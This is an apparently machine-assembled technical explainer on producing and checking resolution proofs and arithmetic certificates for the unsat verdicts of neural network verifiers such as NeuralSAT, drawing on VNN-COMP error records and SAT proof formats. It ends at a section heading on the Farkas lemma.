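# Certifying unsatisfiable verdicts of neural network verifiers with resolution proofs and unsat cores

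## What an unsatisfiable verdict claims and why it needs evidence

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a requirement on every input from a stated set. A safety requirement may state that one output of an aircraft collision-avoidance network must stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A robustness requirement may state that an image classifier must give the same answer when every pixel changes by a small amount. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot cover them all.

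A verifier can return an input that violates a requirement when the requirement fails, but when it holds, the verifier usually outputs a single word that the user has to trust. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been building verifiers that also produce a proof of this answer, which a second, simpler program can check. The proofs use resolution, a rule of logic that merges two clauses into a new one, and linear programming, where a suitable list of multipliers shows that a set of inequalities is contradictory.

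### The query and its two verdicts

The basic case is a network of ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so once the phase of every neuron (active or inactive) is fixed, the network becomes a linear function. A choice of phases is called an activation pattern, which is total if it covers every neuron and partial if it covers only some.

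A property has the form "if the input satisfies φ_in, then the output satisfies φ_out". To prove it, a verifier looks for a violation. It writes the network's equations as a formula α and builds the query

α ∧ φ_in ∧ ¬φ_out

whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples to the property. If the query has a solution, it is satisfiable, the verdict is "sat", and the property fails. If it has none, the verdict is "unsat" and the property holds. The naming takes some getting used to, because the welcome answer is the negative one. Verifiers also run out of time or return "unknown", and those outcomes commit nobody to anything.

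A sat verdict comes with an input that anyone who has the network can run to check the verdict, however the verifier found it and whatever bugs the verifier has. An unsat verdict covers every allowed input, so no single run can confirm it. In principle, one could solve a linear problem for each total activation pattern, but n neurons have up to 2^n of them. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a small standard benchmark, have 300 neurons each, which allows about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Many of these patterns match no input, but that also has to be shown. Practical verifiers discard patterns in huge groups, and a single mistaken discard can hide a counterexample.

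### A network with two neurons

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, present a verifier called NeuralSAT and illustrate it on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)

x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The inputs are x1 ∈ [−1, 1] and x2 ∈ [−2, 2], and the property is x5 ≤ 0. The query consists of the three equations, the two input ranges and the negated property, x5 > 0.

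Evaluating the network on a single input refutes the opposite property, that x5 > 0 everywhere in this range. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 2, x3 is 2.5, x4 is 0 and x5 is −3.5.

No single evaluation can settle x5 ≤ 0, but the case split here is short enough to do in full. The activation literal v3 means that neuron x3 is active, and ¬v3 means that it is inactive. The literals v4 and ¬v4 are defined the same way for x4. Two neurons give four total patterns.

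| Pattern | Output under this pattern | Values of x5 |
|---|---|---|
| v3, v4 | x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 | at most −0.5, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 |
| v3, ¬v4 | x5 = 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 2 | below −1 |
| ¬v3, v4 | no allowed input has this pattern | none |
| ¬v3, ¬v4 | x5 = −1 | −1 |

The third row is empty because its conditions on x2 contradict each other. An inactive x3 requires x2 ≤ x1 − 2, which makes x2 at most −1, while an active x4 requires x2 > 1 − x1, which makes x2 positive. No row allows x5 to exceed −0.5, so the query has no solution and the verdict is unsat.

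### Boolean search and theory solver

A verifier for larger networks cannot write out the table. NeuralSAT instead divides the work using DPLL(T), an approach that solvers for mixed logical and arithmetic formulas have used for decades. One half is a Boolean search that does no arithmetic. It handles only the literals and some clauses over them, starting with the trivial clauses "v3 or ¬v3" and "v4 or ¬v4", and proposes phases for neurons one at a time.

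The other half, the theory solver, receives the partial activation pattern and decides whether the linear constraints it implies are consistent with the rest of the query. It replaces the ReLU of each neuron whose phase is fixed with the matching linear piece, then uses a linear programming solver to look for a contradiction among the constraints. If that finds none, the theory solver computes bounds on the output by approximating each undecided ReLU with a larger but simpler region. These bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so an upper bound of −1 on x5 rules out a counterexample, but an upper bound of 1 is inconclusive because the true maximum may be lower. The same bounds sometimes show that an undecided neuron can have only one phase, and the theory solver passes that literal back to the search.

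On the example, as Duong and colleagues lay it out, the exchange goes like this:

1. With no phases fixed, x3 is at least 0 and x4 at most 2, so x5 ≤ 1. That is inconclusive.
2. The search tries ¬v4. Now x4 = 0, which gives x5 ≤ −1, and no counterexample can exist under ¬v4. The search records that v4 must hold.
3. With v4 fixed, x1 + x2 exceeds 1. This forces x2 above 0 and x3 to at least 0.5, so v3 follows. The output bound is x5 ≤ 0.5, still inconclusive.
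4. With both neurons active the network is linear, and the linear programming solver finds that x5 > 0 contradicts the input ranges. Nothing remains to try, and the verifier returns unsat.

The second step excluded two total patterns at once, and on large networks nearly all the reduction in work comes from steps like this. In a network with n neurons, a clause with c literals can exclude 2^(n−c) patterns. On the largest network in their evaluation, with 62,464 neurons, Duong and colleagues found that learned clauses had 16 literals on average, so one such clause may exclude 2^62,448 patterns. Most competing tools use branch and bound, which also splits neurons into their two phases but learns no clauses. Learning clauses also exposes a verifier to error, because a single wrong clause excludes just as many patterns as a correct one.

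The user sees none of this. Suppose the property had been x5 ≤ −1, which is false because x5 = −0.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = 2. If a bug made the verifier stop after the ¬v4 branch, where x5 ≤ −1 does hold, it would print "unsat", just as it does for the true property.

### Wrong verdicts on record

Duong and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that it never returns unsat for a satisfiable query, and they report that every tool in their experiments answered correctly. Such a proof covers the algorithm but not its implementation. The developers state in the NeuralSAT code repository that bugs in the implementation produced unsound results at VNN-COMP 2023 and lowered the tool's ranking (it came fourth), and that a later version fixed the bugs.

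VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is the best public record of such errors. Every year the organisers run the competing tools on a common set of networks and properties. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. For most of these problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must provide the evidence. If the organisers run its counterexample through the network and confirm the violation, its answer is accepted and every unsat answer to the same problem is wrong.

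The 2025 organisers scored the results twice. In the first round, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. In the second, they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ because some counterexamples that worked on the entrant's hardware narrowly failed on the organisers' machines.

| Tool | Incorrect answers, exact check | Incorrect answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Fall in accepted unsat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
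| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns give the published counts of incorrect answers, which include both wrong unsat verdicts and sat answers that lacked a valid counterexample. The increase between the two columns comes only from wrong unsat verdicts, because for each tool it equals the drop in accepted unsat answers, while the number of accepted sat answers stayed the same. Counterexamples that passed the looser check therefore contradicted 433 unsat answers.

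That figure needs two corrections before it counts as evidence against verifiers. First, SobolBox, which samples inputs and optimises from the best samples, accounts for 382 of the 433. Its author describes its unsat answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they should not have been taken for proofs. The remaining 51 come from tools that do aim at proof, although NNV also has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Second, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that relaxing a constraint by a tolerance changes the problem and may give a solution to a query that had none. Some of the 51 may therefore have been correct answers to the original question.

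The 2026 rules close that gap by counting a counterexample against another tool's unsat answer only if it satisfies the original specification with no tolerance, in a fixed software environment. If its output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. Under these rules, Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect answers for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts again include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong unsat answers, so each is only an upper limit on a tool's contradicted unsat verdicts. Agate's limit is probably far too high, because its author reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples, and none of its sat answers were accepted.

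Detected errors are rare for the best tools. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer, counting both sat and unsat, against 1,982 accepted unsat answers. But an unsat answer is accepted and earns full points if no other entrant refutes it, regardless of how it was produced. On a benchmark of image-generating networks in 2026, SobolBox received credit for nine unsat answers, one more than either of the two highest-placed tools, even though its author still calls those answers unsound. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) makes the general complaint that when no tool finds a counterexample, the competition treats the property as true by assuming that the verifiers are sound, which is what is in question.

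The choice of benchmark problems can make unsound verifiers harder to detect. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, the proposers removed most instances in which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining instances may not reveal unsound verifiers. Errors can also be missed when counterexamples are easy to find. Many verifiers, including NeuralSAT, start with a quick gradient-based attack and answer sat if it succeeds, so errors in the proof procedure go undetected because it never runs.

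Benchmarks with planted counterexamples can expose false unsat verdicts. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains synthetic networks and properties with counterexamples hidden where gradient attacks tend to miss them. The proving part of the verifier then has to work on a false property, and an unsat answer reveals a bug. In the 2025 version, every instance was satisfiable. SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, starts from 100 random Boolean formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and encodes each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The inputs range over [0, 1], one output tracks whether the formula is true, and another rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The known status of each formula determines the correct verdict for its network, so the benchmark catches both false sat and false unsat verdicts.

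Troxell and colleagues build the opposite kind of problem, using networks that are robust by construction, and give a mathematical argument for that robustness. These problems contain no hidden counterexamples, so they test whether a verifier can complete a hard proof and whether it wrongly reports a violation. The researchers found several numerical tolerance issues and one implementation bug in popular verifiers.

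Tests like these find faulty programs, which developers then repair. They help much less when a user has one network, one property and one unsat answer, because a verifier that passes every synthetic test may still fail on that problem. Reading the source code is hardly an alternative. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its record is good, with 1,947 accepted unsat answers and no entry in the list of errors, but an outsider has little other evidence that its answers are correct.

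### Certificates and proof checkers

A certificate is data that a verifier outputs with its verdict so that someone else can confirm the verdict without trusting the verifier. For a sat verdict, the counterexample is the certificate, and it can be checked by running the network on it, though this check needs some care because of tolerances. For an unsat verdict, the certificate has to be a proof that the query has no solution. A proof checker is a program that reads the query and the proof, checks each step, and accepts or rejects the proof.

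If a query has a solution, the checker must reject every possible certificate for "unsat", including one from a buggy or dishonest verifier. Bugs in the verifier then cannot produce false guarantees. At worst, they cause the checker to reject the proof of a property that holds, which leaves the property unproven but does not mean that it fails.

Trust then rests on the checker, so checking should also be simpler than solving. A checker follows steps the solver has already found, so its running time grows with the length of the proof and it never has to search among 2^n patterns. Its code should be short enough for a person to read in full or for formal methods to verify. In the two-neuron example, a checker would have to confirm that ¬v4 implies x5 ≤ −1, that v4 implies v3, and that v3 and v4 together contradict x5 > 0. It would not need the solver's reason for trying x4 first, or its rules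 for choosing neurons, restarts, gradient attacks or GPU code.

With certificates, VNN-COMP's organizers could question an unsat answer without waiting for another tool to find a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues named mandatory unsat proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, and Ladner and colleagues repeated the goal a year later.

In 2023 Duong and colleagues listed such proofs as future work for NeuralSAT. They argued that extracting a proof should add minimal overhead, because the tool already keeps an implication graph during its search and uses resolution to derive new clauses from conflicts. The graph records which literals the tool chose, which ones it had to infer, and from which clause. They also listed unsat cores, which are subsets of the clauses that are unsatisfiable on their own. These could help a user understand why an unexpected property holds or why the tool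 finds no counterexample to a doubtful one. In the run above, though, the theory solver found both contradictions, the one under ¬v4 and the one under v3 and v4. An implication graph contains no arithmetic, so a proof based only on the graph would include both contradictions without justifying them.

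## How clause learning yields a resolution proof

The implication graph comes from conflict-driven clause learning, the search method used by most modern Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers. Whenever the search reaches a contradiction, the solver uses resolution to derive a new clause that prevents the search from reaching the same contradiction again. A SAT solver that records these steps has a complete proof by the time it returns "unsat". NeuralSAT runs the same search over activation literals, but its clauses depend on the network's arithmetic, which resolution cannot check.

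### Decisions, forced literals and the implication graph

A clause is a list of literals joined by "or" (written ∨), so one true literal satisfies it. When the search guesses the phase of a neuron, the guess is called a decision. The solver then performs unit propagation. It looks for unit clauses, in which one literal has no value yet and all the others are false. It sets the unassigned literal to true, since the clause would otherwise be false. This may turn other clauses into unit clauses, so the solver continues until it finds no more of them.

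Every decision opens a new decision level, starting from level 1. When a clause forces a literal, that literal takes the highest level among the other literals in the clause. Level 0 holds the literals that follow without any decision.

The implication graph has one node for each literal that is currently true. If a clause forced a literal to be true, that clause is the literal's reason clause. Arrows labelled with the reason clause lead to the literal from the literals that made the rest of the clause false. A decision has no reason clause and no incoming arrows.

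Duong and colleagues work through a small example with five neurons and four clauses:

c1: ¬v1 ∨ v2

c2: ¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5

c3: ¬v2 ∨ v4

c4: ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4

c1 means neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is, and c4 means neurons 3 and 4 are never both active. The search has already decided ¬v5 at level 3 and made unrelated decisions at levels 4 and 5. At level 6 it decides v1, and the remaining steps are unit propagation.

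| Literal | Level | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ¬v5 | 3 | decision |
| v1 | 6 | decision |
| v2 | 6 | c1, because v1 is true |
| v4 | 6 | c3, because v2 is true |
| v3 | 6 | c2, because v1 is true and v5 is false |
| conflict | 6 | c4 fails, because v3 and v4 are both true |

Conflict analysis identifies the assignments that caused the conflict and stores a clause that rules out that combination. Simply undoing v1 and trying ¬v1 would also be correct, but wasteful, because the decisions at levels 4 and 5 play no part in the conflict. The search could change either one, try v1 again and fail in the same way.

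### Resolving backwards from the conflict

The resolution rule takes two clauses that contain opposite literals of one variable, "A or v" and "B or ¬v", and derives "A or B", where A and B stand for whatever else the clauses contain. The proof that the rule is sound takes two lines:

Suppose some assignment makes both "A or v" and "B or ¬v" true.

If v is true, B must be true, and if v is false, A must be true, so "A or B" is true in both cases.

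Conflict analysis starts from the clause that failed. It finds the literal in that clause whose variable received its value last, and resolves the clause with that variable's reason clause. Then it does the same with the result. In the example:

1. The failed clause is c4, ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4. The last variable to receive a value was v3, and its reason clause is c2. Resolving on v3 gives ¬v4 ∨ ¬v1 ∨ v5.
2. The latest variable in this clause is v4, with reason clause c3. Resolving on v4 gives ¬v2 ∨ ¬v1 ∨ v5.
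3. The latest variable is now v2, with reason clause c1. Resolving on v2 gives ¬v1 ∨ v5, since the two copies of ¬v1 merge into one.

The clauses can always be resolved. All literals of the failed clause are false, and all literals of a reason clause are false except the one it forced, so the two clauses contain opposite literals of exactly one variable. The literals of the resolvent are again all false, so the next step can start from it.

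The procedure stops at ¬v1 ∨ v5 because this clause has only one literal from the current level, level 6, while the three clauses before it each had two. Such a clause is called an asserting clause, and the solver uses it to determine where to resume. The other literal, v5, became false at level 3, so the solver returns to level 3 and erases all later assignments, including the unrelated decisions at levels 4 and 5. At level 3, v5 is still false and v1 no longer has a value, so the new clause is a unit clause and forces ¬v1. As long as neuron 5 stays inactive, the solver will not try neuron 1 as active again.

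Here the analysis went back to the decision v1, but it can stop sooner. If c2 were ¬v2 ∨ v3 ∨ v5, every path from v1 to the conflict would pass through v2. Two resolution steps would then give ¬v2 ∨ v5, which has only one literal from level 6. Most solvers stop at the first such clause.

The learned clause follows from the clauses already present, so adding it removes no solutions. It remains true after the search erases the assignments that led to it, so NeuralSAT keeps its learned clauses when it restarts, while dropping all its decisions and the implication graph. On 60 hard image-classification problems, Duong and colleagues found that restarts raised the number of verified properties from 38 to 58. A proof log has to continue across restarts because the final contradiction may depend on a clause learned before a restart.

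### Why a conflict at level 0 completes the proof

Resolving the unit clauses v and ¬v gives the empty clause, which has no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it. Since each resolution step preserves truth, a derivation of the empty clause, called a refutation, proves that no assignment can satisfy all the starting clauses.

The solver derives the empty clause when a conflict occurs at level 0. Above level 0, conflict analysis always leaves at least one decision literal, because decisions have no reason clauses to resolve with. Level 0 has no decisions, so every assigned literal has a reason clause and the solver can keep resolving until no literals remain. If it always resolves on the most recently assigned literal first, it resolves on each variable at most once, so it needs at most n steps for n variables.

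Some clauses in this last series are learned clauses, but each learned clause came from its own series of resolutions. If the solver has logged every series (a resolution chain), the chains join into one graph that leads from the original clauses to the empty clause. In 2003 Zhang and Malik, in *Validating SAT Solvers Using an Independent Resolution-Based Checker*, used this argument to build a checker for the SAT solver zChaff. They built it because quite a few entrants in the previous year's SAT solver competition had turned out to have bugs.

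The order of the resolution steps greatly affects the length of the proof. A reason clause contains only the literal it forced and literals that became false earlier, so resolving on the latest literal first ensures that a variable never returns once the solver has resolved it away. Van Gelder, in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* (2012), found that a 2004 release of zChaff's checker broke this rule at level 0, where it picked the literal with the highest variable number. He constructed a family of conflict graphs on which that choice takes 2(2^h − 1) resolutions although 2h are enough, which is 126 against 12 for h = 6. On one industrial formula, the faulty version's proof had passed 102 billion literals when he stopped it, while the corrected version wrote a proof of 14 million. The steps in the long proof were all valid, but the proof was too large to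 be useful.

### The refutation of the two-neuron network

For the two-neuron network from the previous section and its property x5 ≤ 0, the refutation needs theory clauses, which state the theory solver's findings about the arithmetic. If the solver shows that literals a and b cannot both be true in a counterexample, the clause is ¬a ∨ ¬b. If it shows that a implies b, the clause is ¬a ∨ b. The run produces three such clauses.

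| Theory clause | Arithmetic fact behind it | Activation patterns it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| v4 | if x4 is inactive, x5 is at most −1 | v3, ¬v4 and ¬v3, ¬v4 |
| ¬v4 ∨ v3 | if x4 is active, x3 is at least 0.5 | ¬v3, v4 |
| ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 | if both are active, x5 is at most −0.5 | v3, v4 |

Two resolution steps finish the proof:

1. Resolving ¬v4 ∨ v3 with ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 on v3 gives ¬v4.
2. Resolving ¬v4 with v4 gives the empty clause.

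The three theory clauses exclude all four activation patterns, and each is necessary. Without ¬v4 ∨ v3, for example, the pattern with x3 inactive and x4 active would satisfy the other two clauses. No allowed input produces that pattern, but a checker cannot derive this from those two clauses alone.

In the published run, NeuralSAT learns ¬v4 just before it returns unsat. Duong and colleagues explain that the contradiction arose with v3 and v4 both true, and that v4 is the cause because it had implied v3. Their explanation describes the first resolution step in words, but the clause that step needs, ¬v4 ∨ v3, is not among the clauses of the run.

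### What the theory solver has to supply

Every clause in this refutation comes from the theory solver, either directly or by resolution from other theory clauses. NeuralSAT's initial clauses, v3 ∨ ¬v3 and v4 ∨ ¬v4, contribute nothing because they are tautologies, which every assignment satisfies. Resolving a clause with one of them returns the same clause. The initial clauses allow every activation pattern, so without the theory solver the Boolean search would give every neuron a phase, meet no conflict and answer "sat".

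In ordinary SAT solving, the original clauses are the problem, and Zhang and Malik's checker reads them from the same file as the solver, so the solver cannot add to them. A neural network query, by contrast, consists of weights, input ranges and an output condition. It contains no clause such as ¬v4 ∨ v3, which the verifier creates during the run. A resolution proof can only show that these theory clauses contradict one another, and the proof would still be valid if one of them were wrong.

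The clauses v4 and ¬v4 ∨ v3 also hold for the query of the false property x5 ≤ −1 from the previous section, and every solution of that query has both neurons active. If a numerical error leads the theory solver to report a contradiction when both neurons are active, the solver produces ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3. The same two resolution steps then give the empty clause, and a resolution checker accepts the proof of a false property. The bug from the previous section made the verifier stop after the ¬v4 branch. The checker would have caught that bug, because ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 would be missing and the other two clauses do not lead to the empty clause.

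Theory solvers do contain dangerous errors. Van Gelder recalls that an influential 1984 paper on combining decision procedures contained an unsound inference, which other developers adopted. Researchers later found essentially the same bug in many programs. Each theory clause therefore needs its own certificate. For a purely linear contradiction, this can be a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that exposes the contradiction.

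A verifier must record a theory clause before anyone can certify it, and the published NeuralSAT algorithm does not always do so. In its pseudocode, unit propagation receives and updates the implication graph, but the theory solver does not receive the graph. If the bounds show that an undecided neuron can have only one phase, the theory solver adds the literal to the current assignment and marks it with the current decision level, without recording a clause. If it finds a contradiction, it returns "false" without a clause.

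This may not make the verdict wrong. The formal rules in the appendix of the same paper allow the solver to add any literal that follows from the current assignment and the arithmetic, so the proof of soundness covers the step. But conflict analysis requires a reason clause for every literal that is not a decision, and a literal fixed by bounds has none. At level 0, the missing clause breaks the resolution proof, because the argument for deriving the empty clause assumes that every literal at that level has a reason clause. In the two-neuron run, v3 is fixed by bounds at level 0 and has no reason clause.

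To repair this, the verifier attaches a reason clause to every literal that the theory solver fixes. The simplest such clause combines the new literal with the negations of all the literals assigned so far. It is correct, but after 20 decisions it contains the negations of all 20. Clauses learned from it would exclude few patterns, and the search could rarely jump back more than one level. A shorter reason clause lists only the phases that the bound calculation needed, but finding them takes extra work. The verifier can postpone that work until conflict analysis needs the clause, since many of the fixed literals never take part in a conflict.

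The 2023 paper's forecast that proofs would add "minimal overhead" is plausible for the resolution steps. Zhang and Malik measured an overhead of 1.7% to 12% for zChaff, with the lowest percentages on the hardest problems. The forecast gives little information about the overhead from the missing reason clauses or the arithmetic certificates, which have no counterpart in a SAT solver.

Newer versions of the tool add steps that a log would have to cover. The version in *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) explores both phases of a neuron in parallel and shares learned clauses between the branches, so a log has to place each clause before its first use in any branch. This version also fixes some neurons with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, and these results need their own certificates. For networks with few inputs, it splits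 the input ranges instead of the neurons. Activation literals cannot express a condition such as x1 ≤ 0.5, so a proof for those networks needs additional literals. The paper lists verdicts and counterexamples as outputs, but no proofs.

### Resolution traces

The most direct log records which clauses were used to derive each learned clause. Zhang and Malik number the clauses and have the solver write one line per learned clause, with its number and the numbers of its antecedents, the clauses in its resolution chain. In the five-neuron example, the line for c5 would list c4, c2, c3 and c1, in that order. At the end, the solver adds the clause that failed at level 0, along with the level-0 literals and their reason clauses. These changes took fewer than 20 lines of C++.

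The line for c5 omits the literals ¬v1 and v5, so the checker rebuilds them by carrying out the resolutions, confirming at each step that exactly one variable clashes. Zhang and Malik wrote two versions of the checker. One works backwards from the final conflict and builds only the clauses the proof needs, which were between 19% and 90% of the learned clauses in their tests. It was about twice as fast as the other, but it had to hold the whole trace in memory and ran out of memory on the two largest problems. The other version reads the trace from the beginning and deletes each clause after its last use, and it finished every problem.

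On the hardest problem, from microprocessor verification, zChaff learned 2.6 million clauses in about 3.8 hours. The trace was 736 megabytes, and the slower checker confirmed it in under 11 minutes.

Memory remained the main difficulty for this approach. Asín, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, in *Efficient Generation of Unsatisfiability Proofs and Cores in SAT* (2008), studied solvers that keep the proof in memory instead of writing it to disk, which is fast but fails on long runs. They reduced the problem with extra bookkeeping that discards information no longer needed for the proof. For traces on disk, *Practical algorithms for unsatisfiability proof and core generation in SAT solvers* presents a method that has the speed of Zhang and Malik's backward checker but never uses more memory than the solver.

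A log can also record every resolution step, including the resulting clause. Van Gelder prefers this explicit form for the final check because a checker can examine each step in isolation with a fixed number of counters. He argues that the program at the end of the chain must be simple enough for people to trust after reading it. However, the files are huge. On 27 benchmark problems, a trace that lists only antecedents typically needed about 1% as many numbers as the explicit proof, or less.

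### Clauses without their derivations

*Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas* (Goldberg and Novikov, 2003) introduced the opposite approach, which records the learned clauses but not how they were derived. For each clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false, applies unit propagation, and accepts the clause if a conflict follows.

To check ¬v1 ∨ v5, the checker assumes v1 and ¬v5. Clause c1 then forces v2, c3 forces v4, and c2 forces v3, so c4 is false. This repeats the propagation that produced the original conflict. Van Gelder calls the method reverse unit propagation (RUP). For the two-neuron network, the whole RUP proof is one line, the empty clause, because v4 forces v3 and ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 is then false.

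RUP is easy to add to a solver because the solver only has to print clauses it already stores. It also works with techniques that are hard to describe as resolution chains, such as removing superfluous literals from a clause after conflict analysis. In Van Gelder's tests, a RUP proof was typically about 5% of the size of the explicit proof. A RUP proof is larger than a trace of antecedents, because a learned clause often has more literals than antecedents.

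This convenience makes checking slower, because the checker has to search for derivations that the solver made but did not record. When Van Gelder checked each clause of one fairly easy problem as a separate task, the check took 4.2 hours of processor time. A program that reused its work between clauses and wrote an explicit proof took 7 seconds, including the time to check that proof.

Heule and Biere report in *Satisfiability Solvers* that checking a proof of this type usually takes much longer than finding it, partly because solvers constantly delete clauses they no longer need, and a checker that keeps them all has far more clauses to propagate through. Solvers also keep most of their propagation from one conflict to the next, while the checker starts over for each clause. Checking backwards from the empty clause lets the checker skip every clause that no later step has used, which usually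 saves more than half of the checks. Recording deletions in the proof also helps. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler found in *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs* that deletion information cut checking time by a factor of ten on medium to hard problems and brought it close to solving time.

Solver developers preferred the easier format. In 2013 the SAT Competition began requiring proofs in its unsatisfiable tracks, accepting either antecedent traces or clause lists with deletions. According to Heule and Biere, every entrant in those tracks chose clause lists. In 2014 the competition accepted only DRAT, which extends the clause-list format.

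DRAT can be unsound for neural network proofs when the theory solver adds clauses during the proof. Besides RUP clauses, DRAT allows clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, if the formula contains only the clause v1 ∨ v2, a DRAT proof may add ¬v1 ∨ ¬v2, because some assignment satisfies both. Suppose a real counterexample has both neurons active, and the theory solver later produces the correct clauses v1 and v2. Together with ¬v1 ∨ ¬v2, they give the empty clause, and the checker accepts a false unsat verdict. DRAT would not have allowed the extra clause if v1 and v2 had been in the formula from the start, so a verifier can avoid the problem by listing all theory clauses before the first proof step. It can also use only RUP, which is all that clause learning requires.

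### Clauses with hints

LRAT combines the two kinds of log. Each line contains a clause number, the literals of the clause, and a list of hints. For a RUP step, the hints are the numbers of the clauses the checker should use, in the order they force literals, ending with the clause that fails. For ¬v1 ∨ v5 in the five-neuron example, the hints are c1, c3, c2 and c4, which is the resolution chain in reverse. The checker looks up only these four clauses and performs no search, so its code can be short enough for formal verification. A solver can write the hints itself, or a separate program can add them to a DRAT proof.

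An older format, TraceCheck, stores the same information as LRAT for these steps but does not require the antecedents to be in order, so the checker sorts them, which complicates its code. Van Gelder found valid proofs that the TraceCheck program accepted or rejected depending on the order of literals within a clause. Its developers had probably not noticed because their own solvers never produced such proofs.

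Van Gelder's measurements of TraceCheck files illustrate the drawbacks and benefits of hints. He ran the solver booleforce on 12 industrial problems, stored each proof with and without the antecedents, and expanded both versions into explicit resolution proofs. The sizes for one of the problems were as follows.

| Content of the proof file | Size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| learned clauses only (RUP) | 0.051 |
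| learned clauses with antecedents (TraceCheck) | 0.434 |
| explicit resolution steps, from the TraceCheck file | 27 |
| explicit resolution steps, from the RUP file | 1,611 |

The antecedents made the file more than eight times as large, but without them the program found a derivation almost 60 times as long. Expanding all 12 proofs took 44 minutes with antecedents. Without them it took almost two days of processor time, and one proof did not finish because the program ran out of memory. Part of the gap is due to the software, because Van Gelder compared a mature program with his own unoptimised prototype. This problem was also an extreme case. On three much easier problems, the explicit proofs from the RUP files were 14% to 42% shorter than those from the TraceCheck files.

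On balance, recording the antecedents is the better choice for a neural network verifier. A verifier learns far fewer clauses than a SAT solver, so size, the main objection to recording antecedents, matters less. On the microprocessor problem, zChaff learned about 190 clauses per second. In the 2023 experiments, NeuralSAT restarted after 300 branches or 50 seconds, which suggests it explored a few branches per second. At six branches per second and one learned clause per branch, a full 30-minute run would produce about 11,000 learned clauses, a small file in any of these formats. The theory clauses are likely to take up much more space, because each one needs a certificate that refers to the constraints of a network with thousands of neurons.

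## Certifying the arithmetic behind each clause

The refutation of the two-neuron network depends on three theory clauses that a resolution checker must accept without proof. Each clause holds because no input satisfies a corresponding set of linear constraints. A verifier can prove this with a short list of numbers, which a checker can confirm using only multiplication and addition.

### Adding constraints until they contradict

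Multiplying a true inequality by a positive number gives another true inequality, and so does adding two true inequalities. If combining inequalities in this way produces a false statement such as −0.5 ≥ 0, no point can satisfy all of them.

Certifying a theory clause means assuming that all its literals are false and refuting the resulting constraints. In the two-neuron network, the inputs to the two ReLUs are b3 = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 and b4 = x1 + x2 − 1.

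For the clause v4, assume that x4 is inactive, so x4 = 0 and x5 = −x3 − 1. Since x3 is never negative, x5 ≤ −1, which contradicts the negated property, x5 > 0.

For ¬v4 ∨ v3, assume that x4 is active and x3 inactive. Then b4 ≥ 0 and b3 ≤ 0, and the sum goes as follows:

1. Half of x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 is 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.5 ≥ 0.
2. Adding 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 1 ≥ 0, which is b3 ≤ 0 rearranged, gives x1 − 1.5 ≥ 0.
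3. Adding the input bound 1 − x1 ≥ 0 gives −0.5 ≥ 0.

The multipliers are 0.5, 1 and 1. The output x5 does not appear, so this clause holds for any property of the network over the same input range.

For ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3, assume both neurons are active. Then x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 1.5 and x2 ≤ 2 by 0.5, then adding the results, gives x5 ≤ −0.5, which again contradicts x5 > 0.

Checking these certificates prevents the error from the previous section, where a resolution checker accepted a wrong clause, ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3, for the false property x5 ≤ −1. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 2 satisfies every constraint of that query with both neurons active, so no multipliers lead to a contradiction, and an arithmetic checker rejects any certificate the verifier submits for that clause.

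### The Farkas lemma

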